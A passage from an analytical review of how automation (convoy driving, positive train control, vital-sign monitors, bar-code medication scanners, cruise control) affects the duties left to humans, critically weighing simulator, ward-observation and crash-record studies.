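### After the system is off

Automation may also change how people drive after they switch it off. In a German simulator experiment, 19 people drove 12 kilometres by hand behind another car, then 33 kilometres in an automated convoy, then another 12 kilometres by hand. In the convoy, the car steered itself and stayed 0.3 seconds behind the one in front, or 8 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. Such convoys save fuel by keeping vehicles close together.

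Drivers kept an average headway of 2.7 seconds before the convoy and 2.1 seconds afterwards, which put them about 17 metres closer to the car in front at 100 kilometres an hour. A few followed at half a second. More than half called the convoy highly uncomfortable and most thought the gap very close, so they had not simply grown comfortable with it. Their headway returned to its old level after about 10 kilometres.

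A comparison group of 22 people drove the whole 60 kilometres by hand, and their headway grew over time, so tiredness or boredom is an unlikely cause of the shorter gaps after the convoy. The convoy drivers also weaved more in their lane afterwards, but this may not be an effect of the convoy, because the people who drove by hand throughout also weaved more by the end. Both comparisons need some caution, because the researchers added the comparison group later and tested it at a different university, so people were not randomly assigned to the groups.

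This result shows that people can pick up a machine's standards and apply them when they take a task back. It doesn't show neglect of a remaining duty, because keeping the gap was automated in the convoy. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a result closer to such neglect, in which drivers who had used lane keeping continued to take long glances away from the road after returning to manual control.

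### Positive train control

Train crews face a similar division of work. A US locomotive engineer, who drives the train, must obey signals and speed limits and also watch the track. *Positive train control*, which a 2008 law required on US railways, takes over part of the first duty. It stops trains from colliding with each other, enforces speed limits and keeps trains out of sections where people are working on the track. The engineer normally keeps driving, and the system brakes if the train is about to violate one of these limits.

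Years earlier, the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, had asked three specialists what the system might do to crews. Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey (1999), in *"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation*, defined two effects:

- The **reliance effect** is the tendency of engineers, conductors or dispatchers to rely on the automation more than its designers or managers intend.
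- The **distraction effect** is the tendency of frequent or complicated dealings with the automation to draw the engineer away from other duties. These dealings include programming it, monitoring it and working out what has gone wrong with it.

The reliance effect is close to automation complacency. The distraction effect is displacement caused by having to attend to the machine itself. An engineer who typed in train data while passing a person on the track would show the distraction effect even if every entry was correct.

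Sheridan and colleagues list many dangers that positive train control cannot detect, so the crew must still watch for them. Police may place a red flare beside the line, or a stranger may wave both arms to stop the train. A car may be close enough to be hit without touching the rails, and ice may block the air line that works the brakes. In 1997, US trains and road vehicles collided 3,446 times, and positive train control offers no protection against a motorist who ignores a crossing signal.

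They doubted that engineers would take more risks because they felt protected. Locomotives carry recorders, and the new system would log the engineer's actions, so anyone who took advantage of the safety margin would face discipline. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however, the same log could have a bad effect, because it records speed and braking but not how carefully the engineer watches the track.

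They mainly recommended that engineers keep driving by hand, with automatic braking as a last resort, so that their skills stay fresh. They based this on research on aircraft, power stations and cars, and on knowledge of railway work, not on tests of positive train control. One of the three came from the locomotive engineers' union, which had an obvious interest in keeping engineers busy. The list of hazards does not depend on that interest, but the prediction that skills would decay needed testing.

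### Moving maps in the cab

Positive train control gives the engineer a new screen with a map that moves with the train and shows signals, crossings, gradients and speed restrictions for several miles ahead. The map might free engineers from searching paper charts, or it might keep their eyes inside the cab. Young, Isaacs and colleagues tested these possibilities in *Moving Map Displays* with 16 licensed engineers in a full-size cab simulator.

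Researchers randomly assigned each engineer either a moving map on a tablet computer or paper charts. Each engineer then drove two 39-mile trips into Chicago, each lasting about an hour and a half. Ten events on each trip required a response, including a person on the track, a vehicle on the line and a signal that changed from green to red.

The engineers with the moving map handled 80.8% of the events correctly, compared with 75.9% for those with paper. Young and colleagues call this difference significant in their summary. However, when they left out the two "quiet zones", where the engineer must *not* sound the horn, the figures were 77.5% and 73.7%, and the difference could easily have been chance (P = 0.41). With the quiet zones included, they report a highly significant interaction between the type of map, the event and the trip, but the test statistic they print for it is 0.008, which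 is far too small to be significant, so either the statistic or the significance level must be a misprint.

The glances are more confusing still. Young and colleagues counted any look inside the cab of more than two seconds as especially long, a limit they took from research on car drivers. The summary states that engineers with the moving map made 61% more of these long glances than engineers with paper. The results section points the other way:

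| Measure in the results section | Moving map | Paper charts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the run spent in looks inside the cab beyond the two-second limit | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Share of glances longer than two seconds | 25.8% | 27.5% |

Both versions rest on only two of the 16 engineers, one from each group. Any two people differ in how they look around, so neither version is evidence about the map. The paper also gives a rougher breakdown of where engineers looked, based on eye-tracking from more of them. Those with the moving map looked out of the front window about 42% of the time, and those with paper charts about 52%. The map group spent less than 4% of the time looking at the tablet, about as much as the paper group spent looking at the table where their charts lay. Even if the map drew engineers' eyes from the window, time spent looking at the tablet does not explain the difference.

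The event score is also an imperfect measure of watching the track. A rail safety expert gave a point only for the full correct procedure, so an engineer who saw a vehicle on the line and stopped the train, but forgot to radio the dispatcher, scored zero. Most of the events tested memory for instructions, such as slowing to 5 miles an hour over a damaged bridge or asking permission to enter a work zone. One required the engineer to notice that an automatic radio message had not come. Only the person, the vehicle and the changing signal appeared outside without warning, and a map with typed notes about the other events could raise the score even if engineers looked outside no more often. To learn whether the screen draws attention away from the track, researchers would have to score those three events alone, for many more engineers, and record when each engineer noticed them.

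### Predicting errors in the cab

Another way to study a new cab is to calculate where errors are likely and compare the results with the errors engineers make. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Error Analyses Associated with Locomotive Cab Automation* (2022) did this for positive train control and for Trip Optimizer, a system that can control a freight train's speed. One model estimated the engineer's workload from moment to moment. Another, a version of SEEV, predicted which display changes an engineer would miss. A fault tree combined the probabilities of small mistakes into the probability of a serious one.

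The researchers based these analyses on ten simulator sessions, in which three professional engineers drove a 17-mile stretch of track and made three errors.

| Error | What the models predicted | Was automation driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed Trip Optimizer's request for track information, and its later switch to manual | Plausible: high workload and a display that was easy to miss; probability about 1.1% | Yes |
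| Failed to stop before a crossing with a faulty warning device | Not a matter of workload; fault tree gave 3.4% | No |
| Drove about 40% over the speed limit | Display easy to miss; fault tree gave 4.2% | No |

*Investigating Human-Automation Interaction and Human Error in the Locomotive Cab* (Sebok, 2017) describes two errors. In one, a train that should have stopped ran 370 feet past a crossing because the engineer had not allowed for a long downhill slope, although the display showed the slope and the conductor had given a reminder. In the other, the engineer misunderstood a speed restriction, and the train reached 63 miles an hour where the limit was 45.

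The agency counts the missed request and the speeding as successes for the models. This is generous, because the researchers based the analyses on those same sessions. An error with a predicted probability of 1% is "plausible", but so are a great many errors that nobody made. The crossing can serve as a rough check, because engineers had four opportunities to make that mistake. If the true probability was 3.4% each time, the chance of seeing it at least once was

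1 − 0.966⁴ = 0.13

The one failure fits the prediction fairly well. It would fit a true rate of 25% much better, but ten sessions are too few to distinguish between the two.

The errors also provide little evidence about displacement. The engineer who missed the request failed to supervise the automation while also busy with the radio. In the other two cases, the engineers were driving by hand, with Trip Optimizer in manual mode and positive train control not engaged. The researchers note that positive train control, which is designed to catch this kind of mistake, would have prevented the speeding. The stop at the crossing is a better example of a remaining duty, since nobody had programmed it into Trip Optimizer, but the study did not compare how often engineers forgot it with and without automation.

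### Danger, habit and rare events

Drivers who watch a DVD in a simulator risk nothing, and the researchers had invited the drivers in Leeds to bring entertainment. The few studies on real roads suggest that people are more careful there. In earlier work that the Federal Highway Administration describes, drivers of a research car on a public road were more alert with automation than without it, and their minds wandered somewhat less. The agency suggests that people in a simulator may test what a new system can do, while people on a real road are cautious until they know. In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) studied drivers of a Tesla that steered itself and controlled its speed in real traffic. These drivers were highly engaged but did worse on a detection task than drivers in simulators had, possibly because they put safe driving ahead of the experiment.

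Simulators may therefore exaggerate how readily drivers turn to other things. They may also understate it, because caution can wear off over months and the longest study here lasted two weeks. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australians who had owned cars with various assistance systems for an average of 2.3 years. Some described paying less attention as they came to trust a system, and several could no longer park comfortably without a camera. These accounts depend on what people notice about themselves, and drivers who have slowly become less observant may not notice the change. The interviews also can't show how the same people would have changed without the systems. Crash records are needed to find out whether cruise control changes how often people crash.

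Rare events are the hardest to reproduce in these studies. The engineers with the moving maps had to respond to something about every nine minutes, which is often enough to keep anyone watchful. The drivers in the Federal Highway Administration's study met only two surprises in 74 miles, which is more realistic but yields very little data per driver. Drivers also expect another surprise after the first, and pilots in simulators missed far fewer events outside the window once something had startled them.

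An experiment with one true surprise per person would need to be very large. Even if cruise control doubled the rate at which drivers miss a pedestrian, from 5% to 10%, researchers would need more than 400 drivers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, whereas the Federal Highway Administration had twelve.

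## Observation of nurses after part of their work was automated

Unlike participants in simulator studies, nurses on hospital wards have real duties and have used the same machines long enough to form habits. However, researchers can switch a machine on and off in a simulator, but they can seldom find an otherwise identical ward without it. Electronic monitors and bar-code scanners have both changed what nurses do by hand. On most wards, the monitor measures every routine vital sign except breathing rate. The scanner checks the drugs a nurse is about to give and records the time.

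### Why breathing rate gives early warning

The body speeds up breathing when carbon dioxide or acid builds up in the blood, or when oxygen runs low. Severe infection makes the blood more acidic, so it can speed up breathing even when the lungs are healthy. Cretikos and colleagues therefore treat the breathing rate as a sign of serious trouble in many organs, not only the lungs. Opioid painkillers weaken the drive to breathe, so the warning sign in patients who take them may be slow breathing.

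Faster breathing can also keep a patient's oxygen reading normal for a while as the patient gets worse. In one study that Cretikos and colleagues cite, just over half of the ward patients who had a cardiac arrest, an emergency move to intensive care or another serious event had been breathing more than 24 times a minute. Counting breaths could have identified them up to 24 hours before the event. Fewer than 5% of other patients breathed that fast.

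Even so, most counts show nothing unusual. Suppose one patient in 50 is about to deteriorate. Among 1,000 patients, counting would identify about 10 of the 20 who will deteriorate and raise a false alarm for up to 49 of the other 980. More than 900 counts would show nothing unusual. Wickens's model of where people look predicts that people will neglect a check when it so rarely reveals a problem.

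### The one vital sign left to the nurse

Garton (2012), in *An investigation into what influences nurses' practice to not take and record respiratory rate*, describes how nurses used to count breaths. After taking the pulse at the patient's wrist, the nurse kept hold of it and counted breaths while still appearing to take the pulse. In the 1990s, hospitals began bringing electronic monitors onto general wards, which took over measuring pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen. Nurses then had no reason to hold the patient's wrist.

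Losing this disguise matters because people breathe differently when they know that someone is counting. Kallioinen, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative systematic review*, examined 49 studies of errors in manual breath counts. In one, healthy volunteers took 15.4 breaths a minute when unaware of the count and 13.3 when they knew. Counting for 15 seconds and multiplying by four also gave a rate 2.2 breaths lower than counting for a full minute. If both errors applied to a patient who was really breathing 25 times a minute, the nurse would write down 21. Cretikos and colleagues consider an adult breathing more than 24 times a minute likely to be critically ill, but one just above 20 only probably unwell. The volunteers were healthy, though, so the effect on patients could differ.

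Taking the pulse had also made the count easier, much as steering by hand seems to help drivers keep their eyes on the road. Kahneman's single-pool theory would predict relief when a machine takes over the pulse, but automating a task that helps with another can cause displacement even if the machine demands no attention.

Nurses also used to learn more than the pulse rate when they took a pulse by hand. A nurse holding a patient's wrist can feel an irregular beat or cold skin, and Garton warns that a monitor would not identify the irregular beat.

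### Missing counts and invented ones

Kallioinen and colleagues pooled the results of 12 audits of patients' records, mostly from ordinary wards. On average, 58.1% of the breathing rates that staff should have recorded were missing. The average is a poor guide to any one hospital, because the next audit would probably find anywhere from 1.9% to 100% missing. At one British hospital, auditors checked the previous 24 hours of records for 191 patients and found no breathing rates. In 11 Danish hospitals, only 4.4% of 2.8 million sets of observations lacked a breathing rate. Garton's audit in New Zealand found no rate on 54% of charts.

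Rates were often missing even when patients were close to a crisis. The pooled share of missing rates was 47.8% in the period before a cardiac arrest, an emergency move to intensive care or a similar event. It was lower at admission or triage, at 21.6%, possibly because staff expect to learn more from measuring a patient they have just met.

Some of the rates on the charts are probably estimates, as Gonem and colleagues suspected in Nottingham. Three American studies in the review compared the rates staff wrote down with counts researchers made over a full minute.

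| Patients | Two commonest values on the chart | Share of staff entries with those values | Share of full-minute counts with those values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 18 and 20 | 71.8% | 13.0% |
| Emergency department | 16 and 18 | 75.4% | 20.4% |
| General medicine | 18 and 20 | about 69% | about 17% |

Shortcuts in counting explain some of the difference. A nurse who counts for 30 seconds and doubles the result can record only even numbers, so the entries for 18 and 20 also include some patients who breathe 17, 19 or 21 times a minute. If neighbouring rates are equally common, this would double the share in the top row from 13% to 26%. Counting for 15 seconds would have about the same effect, because the entries for 20 would then include patients from four neighbouring rates. Both shortcuts would produce a share far below 71.8%, so staff probably estimated many of the values.

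An audit that checks only for missing entries would miss this. At one Australian hospital in the review, only 2.1% of patients had no breathing rate recorded at admission, but 83% of the recorded rates were either 16 or 18.

An estimate may still contain useful information. Gonem and colleagues cite one study in which automated readings predicted deaths in hospital and nurses' figures did not, and another in which nurses' figures predicted moves to intensive care better than automated ones. The second study's researchers suggested that nurses adjust the number when a patient worries them. But a doctor who reads "20" on a chart cannot tell whether the nurse counted it, adjusted it out of worry or wrote it from habit. Garton saw doctors on ward rounds copy the charted rate into their own assessments, although some had told her that nurses made it up.

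### Did monitors cause the neglect?

One of Garton's interviewees explained the missing counts by saying that "the machine does not do respiratory rate". In *Inter-Observer Agreement in Measuring Respiratory Rate* (2015), Nielsen, Folkestad and colleagues also suspect that staff omit the rate partly because they have to count it and cannot read it off a monitor. In *Why don't nurses monitor the respiratory rates of patients?* (2006), J. Hogan named electronic equipment as a barrier but, according to Garton's summary, also found that nurses knew too little about breathing, relied on intuition and had trouble getting a monitor.

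Garton began her study believing that monitors had led nurses to neglect counting patients' breaths. By the end, she thought monitors had little effect, because nurses had neglected the count before monitors arrived. Her evidence for this earlier neglect is thin. It consists mainly of audits from the 1990s, when monitors were already coming into use, and she dates one important audit to 1991 in some places and 1999 in others. Elsewhere in the thesis she concedes that nobody can confirm whether the equipment changed what nurses did. Kallioinen and colleagues searched databases back to their beginnings, but the oldest study of missing respiratory rates in their review dates from 1999, too late to show what nurses did before monitors.

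There is better evidence that people neglect to count breaths even without a ward monitor. In *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, researchers accompanied family doctors on home visits to acutely ill adults. The doctors counted breaths on only one visit in four. Some thought the rate was less relevant than other vital signs, while others mentioned the time counting took or clothes that hid the chest. When they did not count, they missed the fast breathing in about half of the patients taking 22 or more breaths a minute. These doctors may have carried electronic devices of their own, so the comparison is not perfect.

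Medical textbooks did little to encourage counting breaths either. Cretikos and colleagues cite a survey in which only four of 30 textbooks emphasised the importance of respiratory rate in adults. One stated that the precise figure "is rarely of practical importance". A nurse or doctor who learned from that book would have had a reason to skip the count even without a monitor at the bedside.

The Danish figures suggest that monitors do not inevitably lead to blank charts, since large Danish hospitals in the 2010s probably had them. But monitors may still be one of several causes, and may have made an old weakness worse.

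### Reasons nurses gave

For her thesis, Garton interviewed ten nurses from three New Zealand hospitals by telephone. These appear to be the same interviews that Ansell and colleagues published two years later, so the two publications are one piece of evidence. Three nurses said they always took the breathing rate when required, and all three worked where a new scoring system had made the rate harder to leave out. The other seven said they took it between 70% and 95% of the time. Three admitted estimating rates.

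Interviews like these can reveal motives that charts don't record, but they are a poor measure of how often something happens. The nurses' figures look optimistic compared with Garton's audit, though the audit may have covered different wards. Garton and two colleagues had seen the same problem in an earlier study, in which experienced nurses rated themselves competent in basic life support and then failed a formal test. Nurses who have never worked without a monitor also have no way to know what it changed.

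The monitor finishes its readings in 10 to 15 seconds by Garton's estimate, while a proper breath count takes a full minute. Only one of the ten nurses described routinely counting for that long. A nurse with five patients who need observations every four hours would spend only 15 minutes of a 12-hour shift on full counts. But because the monitor is so fast, the count now takes several times as long as all the other measurements put together, and skipping it saves the most time. This may be why nurses who are short of time drop the breath count rather than another measurement.

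**Interruptions.** One nurse joked that people only saw nurses standing still when they were counting breaths, and took it as an invitation to talk. Taking the pulse by hand used to make the nurse look busy. Talking also changes a patient's breathing, which ruins the count. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a survey of 41 intensive care units in which staff had not recorded 65.0% of hourly breathing rates by day and 65.8% at night. If daytime bustle were the main cause, fewer rates should have been missing at night, unless smaller night staffs cancelled out the benefit.

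Some nurses skipped counting breaths when they saw little value in it. Several nurses in Garton's study did so for patients who seemed stable, had been on the ward for weeks or were chatting normally. *Robust Non-Contact Monitoring of Respiratory Rate using a Depth Camera* describes a study of 79 nurses, who often put other work first unless the patient was a child, struggled to breathe or had a history of lung disease. This may be a sensible use of limited time if nurses can tell by sight which patients need the count.

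Research on doctors suggests that nurses often can't recognise an abnormal breathing rate just by watching a patient. *The accuracy of respiratory rate assessment by doctors*, a study from a London teaching hospital, used videos of mock patients breathing 6, 30 and 72 times a minute. Judging by eye, only 48% of the doctors recognised all three rates as abnormal. Doctors with more experience were less accurate, which the study suggests may be because they measure the rate less often. Nurses watch patients breathe every day and could be better at judging the rate, but such extreme rates should have been easy to recognise.

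Low value does not explain every missed breathing count. One nurse said that colleagues mostly missed the count when patients needed observations every five or ten minutes after an intravenous painkiller. These counts matter most because such drugs can slow or stop a patient's breathing. Nurses probably miss them because they have too much work and too little time, though Garton suspects that some do not understand the danger.

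In a survey that Cretikos and colleagues cite, only 56% of nurses understood that an oxygen reading does not show whether a patient is breathing adequately. *Pulse oximetry and the enduring neglect of respiratory rate assessment* argues that nurses may wrongly value the reading above the breath count. If so, the machine would contribute to neglect of the count by displaying a number that seems to measure the same thing. A pilot who relies on a traffic display that leaves out some aircraft has the same problem. Teaching nurses about oxygen readings would then help, but it would not help a nurse who has no time to count breaths. The surveys show that some nurses misunderstand the reading, but not that this makes them skip counts, and none of Garton's themes concerned it.

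### A comparison that could settle it

A hospital that was about to buy monitors could install them on randomly chosen wards first and on the others a year later. Researchers would measure how often nurses counted breaths on both groups of wards, before the first monitors arrived and again while only half the wards had them. The effect would be

(change on wards with monitors) − (change on wards still waiting)

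If the share of required counts that nurses made fell from 70% to 50% on wards with monitors, and from 70% to 65% on wards still waiting for them, the monitors would account for a loss of 15 percentage points. This estimate would hold only if staffing and charts stayed the same on both groups of wards. That condition is especially important because many hospitals introduced early warning scores, which increase recording, in the same years as monitors.

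Trained observers would need to watch whether nurses count breaths, since the rate on the chart can be an estimate. An easier check would be whether breathing rates such as 18 and 20 appeared on charts more often after the monitors arrived. Researchers could also have some nurses keep taking the pulse by hand while the monitor made its other measurements. If those nurses counted breaths more often than the others, no longer taking the pulse by hand would be part of the cause of any decline in counting.

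Most hospitals already have monitors, so removing them may be more practical. Garton cites a 2011 report of a British hospital that tried going back to manual observations and noted fewer cardiac arrests. The result is encouraging, but nurses who measure everything by hand also touch patients more, feel their pulses and spend longer at the bedside. Any of these could have helped, and the number of cardiac arrests also varies by chance. The hospital would also have had to record breath counts to learn what happened to the duty that had stayed manual.

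Garton recommends that hospitals remove monitors even though she concludes that they are not the main reason for missed counts. Her argument depends largely on what nurses learn through touch. Hospitals would have to weigh that benefit against the time and accuracy they would lose in measuring the other signs, and her interviews do not show how large those losses would be.

### What the bar-code scanner takes over

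Drug rounds offer a case in which the machine also keeps a record of the nurse's work. In 1999 and 2000, three hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the armed forces, began to use *bar code medication administration*. The routine works as follows:

1. The nurse wheels a cart with a laptop to the patient and scans the patient's wristband. The laptop lists the drugs that are due.
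2. The nurse scans the bar code on each drug. If the drug matches the list, the system records that the patient received it at that moment.
3. If the drug, dose, form or time is wrong, a warning appears on the screen.

The scanner automates much of the checking and all of the routine record-keeping. The nurse must still notice when an order was wrong from the start, give the drug with the correct technique, and respond to anything else that happens on the ward, such as a confused patient climbing out of bed.

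Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, report what happened to this work. One observer followed seven nurses at one hospital for 21 hours before the system arrived, then 26 nurses at all three hospitals for 60 hours afterwards. The observer took detailed notes and asked nurses about their decisions. From 67 incidents, Patterson and colleagues identified five harmful side effects:

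- The system removed some overdue drugs from the list without asking, which surprised nurses.
- Nurses and doctors coordinated less well.
- Nurses dropped steps when they were busy.
- Nurses gave higher priority to activities the system monitored.
- Staff found it harder to depart from the usual sequence when a patient needed something different.

### When the computer times the nurse

Nurses who gave a drug more than about an hour late had to type an explanation into the system. Patterson and colleagues saw nurses at every hospital become anxious about these explanations. Many said soon after the change that giving drugs on time now mattered much more. Several worried that managers could now easily compare individual nurses, which had been laborious with handwritten charts.

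Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that nurses would neglect fall prevention in this situation, because the system recorded a late tablet but not a nurse who stopped to prevent a fall. Before the system arrived, the observer had watched a nurse on a chemotherapy ward interrupt a drug round to fix the restraints of a patient at risk of falling. After the same interruption now, the computer would prompt the nurse to explain why the next drugs were late.

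One nurse told the researchers she thought other nurses would put off urgent tasks to avoid giving drugs late. Patterson and colleagues do not report seeing a nurse do this, and they call for more research on the trade-off. They established that nurses felt pressure to give drugs on time and why they felt it, but did not establish that patients lost any care as a result.

One incident even suggests the opposite, since a nurse put the patient ahead of the record when the need was obvious. The nurse expected a doctor to order heart drugs for a new patient with chest pain, found the orders still waiting for a pharmacist's approval, and borrowed one of the drugs from another patient's drawer. The nurse gave the dose before the system could record it, moved on to another patient and entered it hours later, and the system recorded the wrong time. A gradual shift is more likely with duties whose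 neglect causes no immediate trouble, such as checking on a quiet patient.

Managers could make the pressure stronger or weaker. Patterson and colleagues expected it to last if hospitals rewarded punctual nurses or punished slow ones, and to fade if hospitals made clear that preventing falls came first. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of interview and observation studies, likewise found that comparing the scanning performance of nurses or wards discouraged staff. Staff also felt guilt and stigma when they could not complete the scanning procedure.

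### Bypassing the scanner to protect another check

Every nurse the observer followed typed in at least one patient's number instead of scanning the wristband, which weakens the protection against giving drugs to the wrong patient. Some nurses did this deliberately, not out of carelessness. They were trying to spot mistakes in the drug orders while they prepared the doses, and patients whose wristbands they scanned would often ask for something and break their concentration. Much like participants in the complacency experiments, these nurses neglected part of the automated procedure to protect a duty they still did by hand.

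Nurses also had more ordinary reasons for typing the number. Wristbands often failed to scan, the cart was heavy, and nurses did not want to wake sleeping patients. A computer log would have recorded only that the nurse typed a number. The observer could learn the reason by watching and asking, but 81 hours with a few dozen nurses cannot show how common each reason was.

The remaining duty most clearly lost was doctors' review of patients' drug orders. Before the change, doctors could glance at a paper drug chart by the bed. Afterwards, seven trainee doctors in a discussion all said they did not look through a patient's orders in the new system unless someone asked a question, because it took too long. They estimated that they had reviewed each patient's orders about three times a week at another hospital that used paper. That estimate relies on memory and comes from a different hospital,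 but all seven agreed, and the extra time is a plausible reason for reviewing orders less often.

The system also created new work. One pharmacist estimated that approving an order for a gradually decreasing dose used to take less than a minute. After bar codes were introduced, the observer watched a pharmacist spend 17 minutes splitting one such order into 14 that nurses could scan. The scanner may therefore save nurses time at the bedside but add to their colleagues' work.

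### Benefits of scanning

Patterson and colleagues set out to find harmful side effects and did not measure whether the bar code system prevented errors or improved other work. Patterson said in Relias Media's *Medication bar codes can work but problems persist* that the team generally viewed the system as successful. The team also had no observations from before the change at two of the three hospitals, so differences between hospitals could account for some of what the observer saw.

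*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* (2021), a later study, compared medication errors in a hospital before and after it introduced scanning together with a machine that packed single doses. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, and the share with a potentially harmful error fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes could have contributed, but a tenfold fall in potentially harmful errors would be hard to dismiss.

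After the change, the error rate was 13.0% for doses that nurses scanned and 19.5% for doses they did not scan. If every dose belonged to one of those groups, the overall rate of 15.8% implies that nurses scanned about 57% of doses. The error rate for unscanned doses was the same as the rate for all doses before the change, so nurses showed no sign of becoming careless with drugs the scanner did not check. That would be reassuring after the losses on unmarked tumours, but the comparison is uncertain because the kinds of drugs nurses left unscanned may not have been typical of all the drugs they gave before.

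Scanned doses had lower rates of every type of error except wrong technique in giving the drug and wrong handling of it. A scanner can confirm that a tablet is the right one, but it can't check whether the nurse should have crushed it. Nurses still handle and give drugs themselves, and any attention that scanning freed did not measurably reduce their errors in those tasks.

Time saved by automation might have gone to other tasks. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026), pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time partly because it replaced a second colleague's check of the drug. That colleague could then do other safety work. But a colleague can notice a problem that scanning does not check for, such as a dose that matches the order but seems too large for the child.

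Observers would have to time the remaining duties as well as the drug round to find out where the time goes. Hospitals could test the effect of the late-dose prompts more directly by switching them off on randomly chosen wards while keeping the scanners. If nurses on those wards answered calls for help sooner or interrupted more drug rounds to prevent falls, the record of lateness would be drawing nurses away from other safety duties, and hospitals could remove it without losing the scanners' protection against wrong drugs.

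## Crash statistics, clinical records and accident reports

An observer on a ward can see a nurse skip a breath count, but only records of crashes, cancers and deaths can show whether such neglect does harm. These records cover far more people than any experiment. But crash records rarely include what the driver was looking at, so if crashes rise after automation, the cause could be displacement, complacency about the machine, or something unrelated to attention.

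### Cruise control and lane keeping

*Rethinking Advanced Driver Assistance System taxonomies* (de Winkel and Christoph, 2025) collects published estimates of how 28 driver-assistance systems affect crashes on real roads.

| System | What it does | Change in crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Steers the car back when it drifts | −19.1% |
| Driver monitoring | Warns a driver who seems drowsy or distracted | −14% |
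| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes when a collision is close | −10.7% |
| Adaptive cruise control | Holds a speed and a gap | +8% |
| Ordinary cruise control | Holds a speed | +12% |

De Winkel and Christoph relate the pattern to how urgent the situation is when a system acts and how much control the system takes. Emergency braking acts for a second or two, and the driver does all the driving until then. Cruise control can take over a task for an hour, long enough for the driver's attention to settle on something else. If displacement causes crashes, the effect should appear with cruise control rather than emergency braking. But a model based on urgency and control accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the estimates, so most of the differences have other causes.

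Nevett reports in *This common safety feature may increase the chance of a car crash* that De Winkel and Christoph suggest drivers supervise cruise control too little because they expect too much of it. If they are right, the lack of supervision is due to complacency rather than displacement.

The figure for adaptive cruise control is uncertain. *Adaptive Cruise Control Leads to More Accidents, Study Says* (Smith, 2025) gives the increase as 1.8% and describes the 8% as a single data point, with other estimates showing a slight reduction. The European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report ADAS 2021* (2021) had already listed the evidence on adaptive cruise control as "conflicting results".

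### Could something else explain the extra crashes?

*Geavanceerde rijhulpsystemen (ADAS)* (2024), an analysis by the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), reports the same 12% for ordinary cruise control. De Winkel and Christoph drew partly on insurers' reports, so the two figures may have the same origin and should not count as independent confirmation.

The insurers studied 692,951 private cars from model years 2015 to 2022, of which 14.9% had at least one crash. The 12% increase they found was in the odds of a crash. If 14.9% of cars without cruise control crashed, that increase would mean 16.4% of cars with it did.

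The insurers adjusted for the car's age, weight, power, price, make and mileage, and for the policyholder's age, driving experience and place of residence. They did not adjust for road type, but this probably does not explain the result. Motorways have fewer crashes per kilometre than town streets, so if people with cruise control do more of their driving on motorways, they should have fewer crashes for the same mileage. The missing adjustment would therefore tend to make cruise control look safer than it is.

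A bigger weakness is that the insurers knew which cars *had* cruise control but not when drivers used it. Cruise control can't affect a crash that happens while it is off, so its effect while on would have to be larger than 12%:

increase while in use = overall increase ÷ share of crashes that would have happened anyway in the driving done with it on

If that share is a quarter, cruise control would have to raise the risk by 48% while it is on. If it is a tenth, the risk would have to more than double. Many insured crashes happen in car parks and on town streets, where few drivers use cruise control, so the share is probably small. An effect that large is hard to believe. More likely, the owners or the cars differ in some way the insurers did not measure.

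The result for lane keeping raises the same suspicion. Cars with it had 37% lower odds of a crash, about twice the reduction that de Winkel and Christoph report. Lane keeping can prevent only crashes in which a car drifts out of its lane, so some of the reduction probably comes from other equipment on the same cars or from the caution of the people who buy them.

The insurers also looked at crashes on 81 days with severe weather warnings. They state that with cruise control the chance of a crash doubled in bad weather, but their chart stops at an increase of 30%, so they probably mean that the increase itself doubled, from 12% to about 24%. Drivers have good reason to switch cruise control off in a storm, so if using it caused the extra crashes, one might expect the increase to shrink. It could still grow if the few who leave it on lose control on wet roads, but that would not show whether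 they were paying less attention. In *Lane-keeping and Collision Detection reduce crash risk by more than 30 percent*, a notice about the study, the association says that further research into when and how people use the systems could help explain the increase.

Cruise control can also raise risk without distracting the driver. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers with adaptive cruise control tended to set it above the speed limit, and estimated that this raised their risk of a fatal crash by 10%, according to Insurance Journal (2021). The estimate came from a statistical model of 40 drivers around Boston, not from actual crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Adaptive Cruise Control Raises Crash Risks, U.S. Study Finds* (2021). In a Dutch study on real roads, however, drivers with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were less likely to speed than when driving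 by hand, and less likely to follow within one second of the car in front, according to eDriving.

A breakdown by type of crash might separate displacement from the other explanations, which none of these studies can do. Displacement should increase crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and cars from side roads. Complacency should increase crashes in which the system fails to brake for something in front. Higher speeds should make all types worse. To rule out differences between owners, researchers would also need to know whether the system was on at the time of the crash, which many newer cars record.

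### Drivers who owned the system and drivers who borrowed it

Cameras inside the car can show what crash records leave out. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, used recordings from two earlier studies by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. People drove their own cars for a year in one study and a borrowed car for a month in the other. The cars in both studies could control speed and steering at the same time, and the report compared how people drove with these systems on and off.

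The Colorado Department of Transportation's *New Tech Can Create Complacent Drivers* reports that owners were nearly twice as likely to drive distracted with the systems on as with them off, while borrowers were less likely to drive distracted with them on.

Drivers choose when to switch the systems on, and that choice alone can produce a difference in distraction. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that people become careless as they learn to trust the car. Suppose a driver uses a phone for 20% of the time on motorways and 5% of the time in towns, whether or not the systems are on. If the driver uses the systems only on motorways, and the driving without them is half motorway and half town, phone use will be 20% with the systems on and 12.5% with them off. The driver would appear 1.6 times as distracted with the systems on, although the systems had no effect.

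This cannot easily explain both results, though. Borrowers probably also used the systems mostly on open roads, which should have made them look *more* distracted with the systems on.

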